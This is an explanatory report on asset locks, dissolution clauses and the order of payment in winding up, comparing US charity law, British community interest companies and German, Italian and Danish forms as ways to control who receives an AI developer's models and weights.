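# Asset locks and dissolution clauses for organisations that hold transformative technology

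## What is an asset lock, and what can it protect?

An asset lock is a legal rule that stops people from taking an organisation's assets for private gain, both while it operates and when it closes. A dissolution clause is the part of a founding document that names who receives the remaining assets when the organisation closes. Charities and community businesses use both, mostly to keep buildings, land and money in public or community use. The same rules could apply to transformative technology, which could change a whole economy or the balance of power between states. Advanced artificial intelligence is the leading candidate. Some AI developers have written a public purpose into their founding documents, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit. For such developers, these rules could help determine who gets their models if they close, sell up or run out of money.

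### Who has a claim on what

A company is a legal person that signs contracts and owns assets in its own name. Its shareholders own shares in the company, not its machines or its code. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) lists shareholders' powers to elect directors, sue them on the company's behalf and vote on proposals. Shareholders also receive any dividends the directors pay and, if the company dissolves, whatever is left after all other claims are paid. In Delaware, where most large US companies register, the board can sell everything the company owns if the holders of a majority of the voting stock agree (Delaware Code, *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*).

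A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a profit, and many do, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it. Hwang and Lund count about 1.3 million nonprofits in the United States, including universities, social clubs and charities. Charities are the nonprofits whose purposes the law recognises as benefiting the public. Because nonprofits have no shareholders to complain, the job of monitoring their managers falls mainly to the state attorneys general, the law officers who supervise charities. Hwang and Lund say these offices generally lack the resources and incentives to monitor managers carefully.

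A nonprofit can also own a business. The legal scholars Eldar and Orberg give Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex as examples of companies that charitable foundations control. The foundation owns shares, while the company owns the drug patents or the brewery. A lock on the foundation therefore protects its shares but does not by itself cover the company's property. The company may also have other shareholders, who take profits out of it. Some AI developers have put a nonprofit or a trust above a for-profit company, so this gap affects them.

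A trust is a legal relationship, not a legal person. Britain's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* adopts the definition in an international convention, under which a person called the settlor places assets under the control of a trustee, for the benefit of somebody else or for a specified purpose. The assets form a separate fund outside the trustee's own estate, so the trustee's personal creditors cannot take them if the trustee goes bankrupt.

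The public benefit corporation (PBC), the form most easily mistaken for an asset lock, is a for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that PBC directors need not maximise shareholder value when they approve a change of control, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). A PBC board could presumably turn down the highest bidder for its models on that reasoning. But the same reasoning also protects directors who approve a transfer of control. The directors who won the case had approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake in a student-finance company from 25% to nearly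 85%.

The public cannot enforce the balance either, because only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. The PBC statute has no rule of its own about assets left at dissolution, so they go to the shareholders under ordinary company law.

### The order of payment when an organisation ends

Winding up an organisation means collecting its assets, paying its debts and handing over what is left. How much is left depends on the order of payment.

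The insolvency practitioner David Kirk lists nine steps for a British company that cannot pay everyone in *Who gets paid first when a company goes into liquidation?* Lenders with a fixed charge, which is security over a particular asset such as a building, are paid first from the money that asset raises. The costs of the liquidation and the liquidator's fee come next, followed by preferential creditors, chiefly the tax office for certain taxes and employees for the first £800 of unpaid wages. The liquidator then sets aside some money for unsecured creditors before paying lenders with a floating charge, typically banks with general security over the business. Suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors divide what remains. Creditors may then claim interest if any money is left, before shareholders, who come ninth.

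The order of payment is similar in the United States. FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers, lists secured bondholders first and common stockholders last. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns that common stock in a bankrupt company is likely to be worthless.

A solvent organisation must still pay its debts before it gives anything away. In Delaware, it must also provide for claims that nobody has yet brought but that are likely to arise within a set period after dissolution, which can be as long as ten years. For an AI developer, these claims could be large and hard to estimate, since authors might sue over training data and users over harm. The remaining assets then go to the stockholders. For a nonprofit, the Delaware Code lets other law and the corporation's founding documents override that last step, which allows a dissolution clause to name a different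 recipient.

What is left once the organisation has paid its debts is its residual assets. A dissolution clause disposes of these and of nothing else.

### During life, at the end, and on a date

A ban on paying out profits does little if the members can divide the assets among themselves later. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, showed this with an imaginary nursing home. Its founders make themselves the only voting members, charge residents more than the care costs, and put the surplus into new buildings. After some years they sell the buildings, dissolve the corporation and divide the cash. The buyer could be a second nonprofit that they control, which borrows the money for the purchase, and they could then begin again. Many state statutes at the time allowed this for nonprofits that were not charitable, which Hansmann called an "enormous loophole".

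A dissolution clause that names a worthy charity achieves little if the directors can give the assets away, or sell them cheaply to a friend, the year before the organisation closes. A working lock has to protect the assets while the organisation is operating as well as when it closes.

British law imposes an asset lock on the community interest company (CIC), a type of company that must serve a community. The government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* describes the lock as compulsory and permanent. While the company operates, it may transfer assets only in certain ways. When it is wound up, shareholders get back the capital they put in and any unpaid dividend, and the remainder goes to an asset-locked body, which is a charity, another CIC or a similar organisation with its own lock. The Community Shares Handbook's *Asset lock provisions*, written for British co-operatives and community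 societies, defines an asset lock more narrowly as a device that keeps residual assets from members, which emphasises what happens when the organisation is wound up.

Locks also differ in who makes them. Parliament imposed the CIC's lock, while in other organisations the members voluntarily write one into the rules. Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021) points out that a voluntary lock is weaker because the members can amend it, although the rules can require a large majority to do so. The same guide lists insolvency and liquidation as events that override such a lock.

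A sunset clause ends an organisation, a power or an obligation on a set date or event unless somebody renews it. Delaware allows a simple version, in which a corporation's certificate sets the date it will cease to exist. The corporation expires on that date even if its managers forget to file the closing papers. It then continues for three years, or longer if the court so directs, to settle its affairs but not to carry on its business. This kind of clause sets when the corporation ends, but not who benefits. An AI company with an end date and no asset lock would begin distributing its technology or the proceeds to its shareholders on that date.

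### A lock on value and a lock on the asset itself

A CIC could sell all its software to a private company at a fair price and still comply with its asset lock. *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* originally barred a CIC from transferring assets "other than for full consideration", meaning a full price, with exceptions for transfers to asset-locked bodies and for the benefit of the community. The government guidance explains that a sale at market value is acceptable because the company "retains the value of the assets transferred". Elsewhere the same guidance states flatly that no assets can go from a CIC to an ordinary limited company, but read alongside the list of permitted transfers, that can only mean transfers below market value.

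A lock on value lets the organisation sell the asset but commits the proceeds to the public purpose. A lock on the asset itself is stricter, because the organisation must either keep the asset or pass it to an eligible body. Handing over the asset itself instead of the money from its sale is called a transfer in kind.

Suppose an organisation has technology worth 900, cash of 100 and debts of 300. Its assets total 1,000, so its residual assets, after subtracting the debts, are 700.

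- **Ordinary company.** The shareholders receive the 700, normally as cash after the liquidator has sold the technology.
- **Lock on value.** The technology goes to the highest bidder for 900. Creditors take 300 of the 1,000 now in the bank and a charity receives 700. No insider has gained a penny, and a private buyer has the technology.
- **Lock on the asset itself.** Nobody may sell the technology to a private buyer, so only the cash is available for the debts. It covers 100 of them. Someone must find the other 200 before the technology can pass, because creditors rank ahead of any recipient.

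The missing 200 might come from the recipient, a donor or a government. If the recipient pays it, it gets something worth 900 for 200 and is 700 better off, as the charity was under the lock on value. So the stricter lock need not leave the public side with less value, but it does require cash when the organisation has none. The looser lock is also hard to reverse, since a charity with 700 cannot buy back technology that costs 900.

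The looser lock is probably the better rule for most community assets. A youth club that has outgrown its building should be free to sell it and buy another, and a bank will lend more readily against a building that it can sell. The case for the looser lock is weaker when the public purpose depends on who controls the asset. If founders promised to keep a powerful AI system out of purely commercial or reckless hands, a large payment to charity would not fulfil that promise.

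### What an AI developer has to hand over

An AI developer's technology consists of several assets, some much easier to transfer than others. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, lists datasets, the pipelines that process them, trained models and model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) adds the licences and outside infrastructure on which such systems depend. The table's estimates of lasting value are rough because courts have handled almost no bankruptcies centred on AI assets, and there is little record of what these assets sell for.

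| Part | Can the developer own it? | Can it pass to a recipient? | How long does it keep its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mainly as a trade secret; copyright is uncertain | Yes, as a file, unless a licence on the underlying model or data forbids it | Often months, until better models appear |
| Code | Yes, apart from licensed and open-source parts | Yes, for the parts it owns | Longer, if someone maintains it |
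| Training data | Partly; much of it belongs to customers, publishers or other outsiders | Its own data, subject to privacy law; licensed data often only with consent | Often years |
| Patents | Yes | Yes | Up to about 20 years from filing |
| Trade secrets | Yes, while they stay secret | Yes, to a recipient that keeps them secret | Until they leak or rivals catch up |
| Compute contracts (rented processing power) | Only a right to the service | Often only if the provider agrees | Until the contract ends |
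| Staff knowledge | No | Only if the people move too, or write it down | Weeks or months after they leave |

Most of the difficulty in transferring assets comes from licences. Courts have held that a company with a non-exclusive licence to someone else's intellectual property may be unable to assign it without the owner's consent, and bankruptcy does not give a company more rights than it had before. Chafetz and colleagues consider a company that has refined another firm's model and one that only rents access to a model. Both may have little to transfer. The article deliberately excludes developers that built the model they provide, the case of most interest here. Such a developer should be in a stronger position, though it will also have licensed some of its data and rented much of its computing.

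Unlike a building, model weights can be copied, so a public body could receive a full set while a former employee or an earlier customer keeps another. A lock on weights therefore has to cover copies as well as legal title, and no dissolution clause can bring back a copy that has leaked. Weights are also of limited use without the code that runs them, enough computing power and people who understand the system.

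An asset's market price can also understate the importance of controlling who receives it. An older model may sell for very little once a better one is available, yet still be able to do damage in the wrong hands.

Falling prices also threaten the lock directly. The organisation in the example can pay its debts only while its technology would sell for at least 200. If the price falls from 900 to 150 during a slow winding-up, the organisation has assets of 250 against debts of 300. The creditors can then press for a sale to the highest bidder, and there are no residual assets to pass on under either kind of dissolution clause.

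## How does United States charity law dedicate assets, and where do they go on dissolution?

American charity law locks assets mainly through the tax code. An organisation that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) is exempt from federal income tax, and its donors can deduct what they give. In return, it must permanently commit everything it owns to charitable purposes. Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1 sets out this condition in detail, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies two tests under it. The organisational test covers what a charity's founding documents allow, and the operational test covers what the charity does. The dissolution rule, in paragraph (b)(4), is part of the organisational test, so the IRS reads the dissolution clause when the charity applies for exemption, perhaps decades before anyone has to follow it.

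### A clause in the articles, or state law in its place

A charity can meet the condition by writing a dissolution clause into its articles, the document that creates it. It can also rely on state law, if that law would send the assets to an acceptable recipient. *State Laws Satisfying the Requirements* (Giuliano, 2024), an internal IRS legal memo, sorts the states by whether their law is enough. For nonprofit corporations, the law of six states, including California, is enough by itself. In 13 more, it is enough if nothing in the articles or bylaws contradicts it. Everywhere else, including Delaware, the corporation needs its own clause. The sample clause in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 82-2* (1982) is one sentence long and names no particular recipient.

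A bad dissolution clause can be worse than none. Giuliano gives the example of a clause that leaves everything to one named charity, without a backup in case that charity has closed, refuses the gift or has lost its tax exemption. Many states will follow such a clause instead of repairing it. Founders of an AI developer could easily make this mistake. The institute they trust today might not exist in 20 years, or might not want a system that it cannot afford to run. Whichever charity they named, they would need to add a general fallback to charitable purposes.

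### The permitted destinations

The regulation lists four acceptable destinations and rules out one. The articles may not send assets to members or shareholders.

The broadest destination for the assets is "one or more exempt purposes". These include religion, education, science, testing for public safety and charity, which includes lessening the burdens of government. A body that tests AI systems for dangers could probably qualify under more than one purpose. The wording refers to purposes rather than types of recipient. The commentary *IRS and Dissolution Clauses for Charitable Organizations* uses this point to argue against an IRS ruling that rejected a clause because it named a "specific organization".

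A charity that picks a recipient outside section 501(c)(3) still takes a risk. In a letter to a member of Congress, the IRS (2019) explained that a charity may fund such organisations if it keeps control over how they use the money, keeps records showing that they used it for exempt purposes, and limits its grants to specific projects that further the charity's own purposes. A charity that is dissolving can hardly meet the first condition, because it will soon cease to exist.

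The assets may also go to the federal government. The regulation does not list suitable agencies, so presumably a weapons laboratory could receive an AI model as readily as a science agency could. State and local governments can receive assets too, but only for a public purpose. Ardoin notes in *Organizational Test*, an IRS training article, that the clause must specify this, so a clause that left the assets to the State of Ohio without stating a public purpose would fail.

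Finally, a court may choose another organisation, and it must pick the use that it thinks will best accomplish the dissolved charity's general purposes.

Foreign governments and international organisations are not on the list, but the words "for example" introduce it, so it is not exhaustive. Most of the evidence on how far they can qualify comes from the rules on when an American foundation may treat a foreign charity as equivalent to an American one. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-53* (2017), the foreign charity's assets must pass on dissolution to another charity or to "a governmental entity for a public purpose". For a charity in Kenya or France, that must include foreign governments. *International Grantmaking*, a guide from the nonprofit law centre ICNL, recommends similar wording. Ardoin also accepts a clause in favour of a "governmental entity", without specifying its nationality.

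The rules on grants are even more permissive. According to CAF America, which helps donors give abroad, grantmakers may treat a foreign government as equivalent to a public charity. They may do the same for an international organisation that the US president has designated by executive order.

None of this settles whether an American charity can name a foreign government or a United Nations agency in its own dissolution clause. The safest clause would probably limit the recipient to using the assets for exempt purposes and name an American charity as the fallback. A president would also have to designate a new international AI agency before it could use the grant rule.

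### The ban on private benefit

While a charity operates, the regulation also bars what lawyers call private inurement, in which net earnings go to private shareholders or other insiders. More broadly, the charity has to show that it serves a public rather than a private interest.

This broader ban also covers benefits to outsiders. In one of the regulation's examples, a museum exhibits and sells work by unknown local artists and gives them 90% of the price. The trustees have no connection with the artists, but the museum still fails the test because its main activity serves the artists' private interests.

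In another example, closer to the position of an AI developer, a nonprofit teaches a programme that its president invented. The president's own company owns the rights, licenses them to the nonprofit for a royalty and sets the tuition fees. If the licence ends, the nonprofit must give the company, for free, any new course materials it has written. The nonprofit fails the test even if the royalty is reasonable. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a nonprofit laboratory that only improved its founder's system and had to hand over the resulting model weights without payment. An ordinary sale to an unconnected buyer is different, because the charity receives as much as it gives up.

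### Cy-près

When a charity's purpose becomes impossible or its chosen recipient no longer exists, courts can apply cy-près, a doctrine whose name means roughly "as near as possible". *The Cy Pres Doctrine*, a 1981 IRS training text, explains how it works for charitable trusts. The court must find that the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. It then considers whether the founder wanted to benefit charity in general or only one particular project. If the intention was general, the court substitutes a purpose as close as possible to the original. Otherwise, most courts let the trust fail, and the property returns to the founder or the heirs.

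The IRS text gives the example of a donor who left money to a hospital for children with tuberculosis. The hospital no longer existed when the donor died, and the heirs claimed the money. The court held that the gift was for the children and that the hospital was only the trustee. It awarded the money to another local hospital for the same purpose.

States still differ on how much general intent they require. According to Giuliano, Delaware law is sufficient to apply cy-près to a charitable trust set up during the founder's lifetime unless the trust document contradicts it, while California law also requires the founder to have shown a general intent to benefit charity. A West Virginia court has held that cy-près does not apply to trusts for scientific purposes, which would be a problem for a technology trust there.

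Choosing a purpose is therefore difficult for an AI trust. If the trust exists only to maintain one named model, it could fail when the model becomes obsolete, and the founder's heirs could claim the weights. A trust for the benefit of humanity avoids that problem but gives a court very little guidance, since a university, a government laboratory and a medical charity might all be close enough to that purpose. The doctrine also directs the court to the nearest purpose, and the recipient that fits it best may not be the one best able to keep a dangerous system secure.

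### What the attorney general must be told

Tax law determines where a dissolving charity's assets may go, but the states supervise the transfer, some much more closely than others. In California, a charity that dissolves without going to court needs the attorney general's written waiver of objections to its distribution plan. According to the California Attorney General's *Dissolution* page, the charity must name each recipient, give the amount, and show that the recipient's purposes are the same as or similar to its own. Under section 6716 of the California Corporations Code, the charity can instead obtain a court decree in proceedings that include the attorney general. Without the waiver, the state will not accept the final certificate of dissolution. This is a fairly strong check because the review happens before the charity transfers its assets.

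California supervises sales less strictly. Under section 5913 of the California Corporations Code, a charity must notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its usual activities. The charity does not need the attorney general's consent, but an attorney general who objects has 20 days to negotiate or go to court before the sale can close.

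The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold for "substantially all" at 75% of the charity's assets, by book value or market value. A charity cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one sale into several. The organisation in the earlier example, with technology worth 900 out of total assets of 1,000, would have to give notice if it sold that technology. A charity whose AI model made up 70% of its assets could sell the model without giving notice. California is stricter about hospitals. Section 5914 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to get the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material amount of its health facilities' assets to a for-profit buyer. Legislators who wanted closer control over AI developers could copy that rule.

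Delaware requires much less. Under the Delaware Code, a nonprofit's governing body may sell all its assets on whatever terms it "deems expedient" and in the corporation's best interests, with a vote of any voting members. If no members have a vote on dissolution, a majority of the governing body can dissolve the corporation. The general sections on sales and dissolution do not require the corporation to notify the attorney general of either. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in DELAWARE* also found no such duty for asset sales, while its *Sale of Assets* survey counts 23 states with rules on the subject. Delaware's attorney general can still supervise charities, but may learn of a sale only through press reports.

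A Delaware charity that works in California remains partly under California's supervision. To end its registration there, it must give the California Attorney General an account of the charitable assets it held in California or received from there. It must also explain how it will use those assets or transfer them to a Californian recipient, or explain why it should not have to.

### Why this is a lock on value

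Neither the federal rule nor the general law of California or New York requires a charity to keep its technology. Section 5911 of the California Corporations Code allows a charity to sell all its assets if the board and, in some cases, the members approve, subject to any charitable trust. In New York, the attorney general may approve such a sale under section 511-A of the Not-for-Profit Corporation Law if the price and terms are fair and reasonable and the sale promotes the corporation's purposes or its members' interests. The condition about purposes might give an attorney general a reason to block the sale of a powerful AI system to a careless buyer. The board would reply that the money also promotes the charity's purposes. An attorney general would find it much harder to prove the effects of a change of control than to check the price against a valuation.

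A 501(c)(3) charity could sell its technology to a commercial laboratory at full price, close, and still comply with its dissolution clause, because by then it would own only cash.

State law leaves room for a stricter lock. Section 6717 of the California Corporations Code allows a dissolving charity to distribute its assets in money or in kind, subject to any trust that covers them. The Code also requires the distribution to follow the charity's articles or bylaws. Founders could require a transfer in kind in the articles, or place the technology in a trust with that condition. But they would have to write the requirement themselves and make it cover sales before dissolution.

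### What losing the exemption can repair

The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption if the charity gives its assets to ineligible recipients. Ezel's *IRS revokes charity after improper dissolution distributions* reproduces a 2010 ruling on a charity that ran bingo games for senior citizens. The charity's founding documents required its remaining assets to go to 501(c)(3) organisations, but 72% went to bodies that were not exempt under that section, including the members' own homeowners association, a volunteer fire department and a couple of hospitals. The charity's officials had thought that any tax-exempt organisation would qualify.

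The IRS revoked the exemption and said it would notify state officials. The charity owed no tax because it had no income in the year in question. The ruling did not order any recipient to return anything. Revocation also ends donors' right to deduct their gifts, which matters little to an organisation that has already closed.

The IRS also revokes charities' tax exemptions for missing paperwork. In Ezel's *Determination Letter 202110030*, a dissolved charity lost its exemption because it never showed where its assets had gone. In Ezel's *Determination Letter 202230009*, a charity that had sold its assets and given the proceeds to other charities lost its exemption after it failed to formally dissolve or answer the IRS's requests for documents.

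Revocation is a more serious threat to a charity that wants to keep operating, since it would owe tax and probably lose donors. But the charity might accept revocation if its technology were valuable enough. A charity with a single rich donor is often a private foundation. According to IRS guidance, a charity can end its private foundation status only by giving its assets to certain public charities, by operating as a public charity, or by paying a special tax.

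State law mainly governs the recovery of the assets. The California Code of Regulations refers to a section on recovering distributions in the state's nonprofit law, but someone has to bring a case. Recovery also works better for money than for model weights, because a recipient can copy the weights.

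## How do British and continental European asset locks work?

Parliament put the asset lock for Britain's community interest companies (CICs) into company law and created the Regulator of Community Interest Companies to enforce it. CICs have no charitable tax exemption, so the government cannot punish them by withdrawing one, as the IRS can with American charities.

*Community interest companies*, the part of a 2004 Act that created this type of company, allows a limited company to become one if a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community. That community can be the whole population, in Britain or abroad, according to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*. An AI developer that promised to benefit humanity could therefore probably qualify if it stayed out of political campaigning.

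### What a CIC can do with its assets

A CIC that is still operating can part with an asset in four ways:

- It can sell the asset to anyone at full market value.
- It can transfer the asset for less, or for nothing, to an asset-locked body named in its articles.
- It can do the same for an asset-locked body that its articles do not name, if the Regulator consents.
- It can transfer the asset for the benefit of the community, as a CIC does when it gives computers to a school.

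The guidance is inconsistent about which transfers need the Regulator's consent. One passage requires consent for every transfer below full value, while others exempt transfers to a body named in the CIC's articles. A CIC planning to give away something valuable would be wise to ask the Regulator first.

Under the full-value rule, a private laboratory could buy a CIC's AI model without the Regulator's consent, whatever the laboratory intended to do with it. A CIC may also have to sell assets to pay the debts of a failed commercial venture, as the Community Interest Company Office's *Asset-locked body* (2019) explains.

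A CIC with shares can pay dividends to private investors if its articles allow it, but the total may not exceed 35% of its profits. On a profit of £1 million, investors could receive at most £350,000, and the other £650,000 would stay in the company or go to the community. Dividends to an asset-locked body named in the articles do not count towards the cap.

The rules also limit other ways investors might take money out. The company may not buy back its shares for more than the shareholders paid for them. If the interest on a loan depends on the company's performance, the rate may not exceed 20% a year. Directors' pay must be reasonable.

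A CIC cannot turn back into an ordinary company. It can dissolve, become a charity, or become a community benefit society, a type of member-owned business that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) registers. The society must have a statutory asset lock, according to the FCA's *Conversion from a community interest company*. A CIC that continues in another form therefore has to accept another lock. Members cannot remove the lock by amending the articles, because the 2004 Act makes any conflicting provision ineffective.

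The Regulator can investigate a CIC, replace its directors, block its transactions and transfer its property to an official holder. But the Act allows the Regulator to use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. Preston (2026) reports in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* that the Regulator opened no formal investigations in 2024–25.

### What happens when a CIC closes

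Regulation 23 of the 2005 regulations governs the remaining assets when a CIC goes through a formal winding-up. It overrides the general insolvency rules and works in this order:

1. The liquidator pays the company's debts.
2. Members with a right to share in the remainder receive it, but no more than the paid-up value of their shares.
3. Whatever is left goes to the asset-locked body named in the articles. If the articles name several, the Regulator can decide how much each one gets.
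4. The Regulator chooses one or more other asset-locked bodies if the articles name none, if the named body is itself closing, or if a member or director objects that the named body is unsuitable and the Regulator agrees.

Before deciding, the Regulator must consult the directors and members as far as practicable, and consider the wishes expressed in the articles. Any member or director can appeal.

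Suppose a CIC has £5 million left after paying its debts, and its members paid £100,000 for their shares. The members receive at most £100,000, and the other £4.9 million goes to the named body. If that body is a charity that is also closing, the Regulator must send the money elsewhere. A CIC limited by guarantee has no shares to repay, so the whole £5 million would go to the named body.

This procedure handles a failed or unsuitable recipient better than the American clauses that name one charity and no backup, but it still has several weaknesses for an AI developer. Regulation 23 does not require the liquidator to transfer the assets themselves, so the liquidator could sell the model and pass on £4.9 million in cash. Only members and directors can formally object to the recipient, so an outside security expert who thought a charity could not protect model weights would have to persuade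 one of them to object.

The range of permitted recipients is also narrow, although it includes foreign equivalents of British asset-locked bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, does not appear to qualify because it is part of a government department. A CIC that wanted to transfer its model to the institute would probably have to do so before winding up, and justify the transfer as a benefit to the community.

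A community interest company does not have to tell the recipient named in its articles that it has been named, though the Community Interest Company Office recommends doing so as a courtesy. A charity may be able to take on a minibus without notice, but it would need time to prepare secure storage and computing power for an advanced AI system.

Closures are common. The CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies annual report 2023 2024* records 3,372 dissolutions in the year, up 16%, though many of those companies presumably had little left to distribute.

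### Community benefit societies

A community interest company (CIC) has no choice about its asset lock. A community benefit society must have some rule against distributing profits or assets to members, but it can decide how permanent to make that rule.

The society can adopt a statutory lock similar to the CIC's when it is founded or later by special resolution. When it closes, members get their share capital back under its rules, and the remainder goes to a charity, a CIC, another society with the same lock, or a similar body, which can be abroad. The Community Shares Handbook describes the statutory lock as the only way to entrench an asset lock permanently. The FCA can issue enforcement notices and order officers who broke the lock to make restitution.

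A society with a voluntary lock can amend it with the FCA's approval. British law also allows societies to convert into companies if at least half the members vote and three-quarters of those voting agree. For an AI developer, the lock would therefore depend on the members' willingness to turn down a buyer's highest offer.

The voluntary lock has the advantage that a society using it can later become a charitable society, which the statutory lock does not allow. Some founders might reasonably want to keep that option.

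### Germany's tax rules and its proposed new company

In Germany, as in the United States, the lock on charitable assets is a condition of tax privileges. Section 55 of the Fiscal Code, in the English translation published by juris, requires an organisation to use its funds only for the purposes in its statutes. Members may not receive profits. If they leave or the organisation closes, they can recover no more than their paid-up capital and the value of any property they contributed, as of the date they contributed it. A founder who contributed software worth €1 million could recover at most €1 million for it, even if it were now worth €100 million.

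The remaining assets must serve tax-privileged purposes (public-benefit, charitable or religious). They can go to another tax-privileged organisation or to a public-law body, such as the state or most German universities. A German founder therefore has a wider choice of public recipients than the founder of a CIC. The lock also applies if the organisation survives but its purpose lapses.

Section 61 requires the statutes to be precise enough for the tax office to check in advance how the assets will finally be used. Germany's Supreme Tax Court applied this strictly in November 2025, according to PwC Deutschland's *Use of assets as restricted by the terms of the charity's governing* (2026). A company's articles left its assets to a public-law body or another tax-exempt organisation, for "charitable and non-profit purposes". The court rejected the clause because it specified neither the recipient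 nor the purpose. The IRS's one-sentence sample clause, which names no particular recipient, would probably fail in Germany for the same reason. An AI developer with a charitable parent in each country would need two different clauses.

An organisation can remove its German asset lock, but it may then owe back tax. If the amended clause no longer meets the rules, the law treats it as having been defective from the start, and the tax office can reopen the previous ten years of tax. The same applies if managers break the commitment in practice. A profitable hospital could owe a large sum, while an AI laboratory that had made losses for ten years might owe little.

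Germany's governing parties have agreed to create a separate legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (company with bound assets), with a lock that nobody can remove. The justice and finance ministries described it in their framework, *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), which the justice ministry published on 4 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Konzept und Rahmen* (2026).

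The company would keep all its profits. Departing members would receive at most what they had put in, and nobody could buy a membership from them. The company could not convert into another German legal form, and could convert into a foreign one only if that form had a comparable lock. Co-operative auditing associations would check compliance. On liquidation, any remaining assets would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

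The company would not need to be charitable, although the ministries are considering a further requirement, such as a sustainable or public-interest purpose. Without such a requirement, the lock would keep assets in business use but not necessarily in public use. A closing AI developer could then pass its technology to a competitor that also had an asset lock but had no interest in safety.

The ministries are considering whether to let founders add other permanent rules, including rules on whether the company may sell its business. This could make the lock much stricter, because a founder could then perhaps prohibit the sale of an AI system altogether, so that the lock covers the system itself and not only its value.

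The framework does not settle whether the lock covers subsidiaries. The Deutscher Anwaltverein (the German lawyers' association) raises this in its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). If the lock covered a subsidiary, the subsidiary's other shareholders would have to accept it too. If it did not, a locked parent could keep its technology in an unlocked company. The same gap exists when a charity owns an AI business.

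The form does not yet exist. A press release from early November, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described it as planned. A motion in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, calls on the government to produce a bill as soon as possible. But *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a response from DIHK, the national chamber of commerce, objects that the form would strengthen neither growth nor competitiveness.

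### Italian co-operatives and Danish foundations

Italian co-operatives build up indivisible reserves, which are retained profits that members may not divide among themselves, even when the co-operative closes. The strictest rules apply to co-operatives that deal mainly with their own members and receive the fullest tax benefits. When one of these closes, its members recover their paid-in capital and any dividends due. The rest goes to a mutual fund, which invests in starting and developing other co-operatives. Co-operatives also pay 3% of their annual profits into these funds. The large co-operative federations run their own funds, and both the federations and the government inspect co-operatives.

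Italian law treats conversion much like closure. A co-operative of the strictest type must give up its special status before becoming an ordinary company. On conversion, it must pay a mutual fund the value of its assets, minus its members' capital and dividends. This clearly locks the value of the assets rather than the assets themselves, since the former co-operative keeps the factory or the software and the fund gets the money.

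Parliament can also change how much an organisation must pay to leave an asset lock. In 2016 Italy allowed large co-operative banks to move their banking business into an ordinary company if they paid the state 20% of their net assets.

Danish industrial foundations protect control of a company. A founder irrevocably gives the foundation the controlling shares, and the foundation has no owners who could take them back. Its charter sets the beneficiaries, which may be scientific research, the company itself or, in some cases, the founder's descendants. British and American charity law would not allow the founder's family to benefit privately in this way.

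The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations. A board needs official permission to change the charter's main terms or dissolve the foundation. If the foundation is dissolved, its remaining assets go where the charter specifies. Boards can get permission, as the Carlsberg Foundation did in 2007 when it lowered the minimum share of the brewer's capital it had to own from 51% to 25%, though it still had to keep a majority of the votes. The change let Carlsberg issue more shares to pay for acquisitions.

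The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter forbids the foundation to sell the special class of shares that gives it control of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. This locks the asset itself, but the lock covers only the shares. An AI company under a similar foundation could still sell its model weights unless the charter or the company's own articles prevented it.

### Do locks deter investors?

The most detailed case that asset locks make companies harder to finance comes from the debate over the German proposal. The Deutscher Anwaltverein argues that investors will not buy shares that can never pay a profit, so a locked company that needs more money than it earns must borrow. Lenders expect interest even in bad years. They cannot take the company's shares as security, or exchange their loans for shares if the company gets into trouble. In an insolvency they would have to seize individual assets, making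 a breakup of the business more likely. For an AI developer, that could separate the model weights from the code and data needed to use them.

The lawyers also point to the recurring tax that the ministries propose in place of inheritance tax, since nobody would inherit the company. For assets above €26 million that do not qualify for relief, the lawyers put the charge at 30% to 50% every 30 years, or roughly 1% to 1.67% of the assets per year.

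Supporters of the new form replied to the general objections in *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, a March 2026 paper. They accept that a lock restricts fundraising, but argue that investors can earn attractive returns from loans whose interest depends on profits and similar contracts without voting rights. Start-ups and medium-sized German companies already use such financing.

This reply conflicts with the ministries' framework, which would ban profit-linked loans and similar contracts because they let outsiders take profits from the company. The supporters say the law must allow them. If the ban stays, the lawyers' objection is strong for any company that must spend heavily for years before it earns much, as AI developers do. Removing it would let the company raise more money, but would again give its investors a reason to push for profit.

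The supporters also say that the company could still sell its whole business and keep the proceeds under the lock. That partly answers the fear of a break-up, but it does not help a founder who wanted to keep the technology away from private buyers.

Neither side measures how much investment companies lose by adopting a lock. The supporters say that companies with similar ownership in Germany and Denmark are as profitable as others, and cite work on Danish foundations by the economist Steen Thomsen, but they give no figures. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret, because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. It would also be of little use in predicting whether a new AI developer could raise its first billion under a lock.

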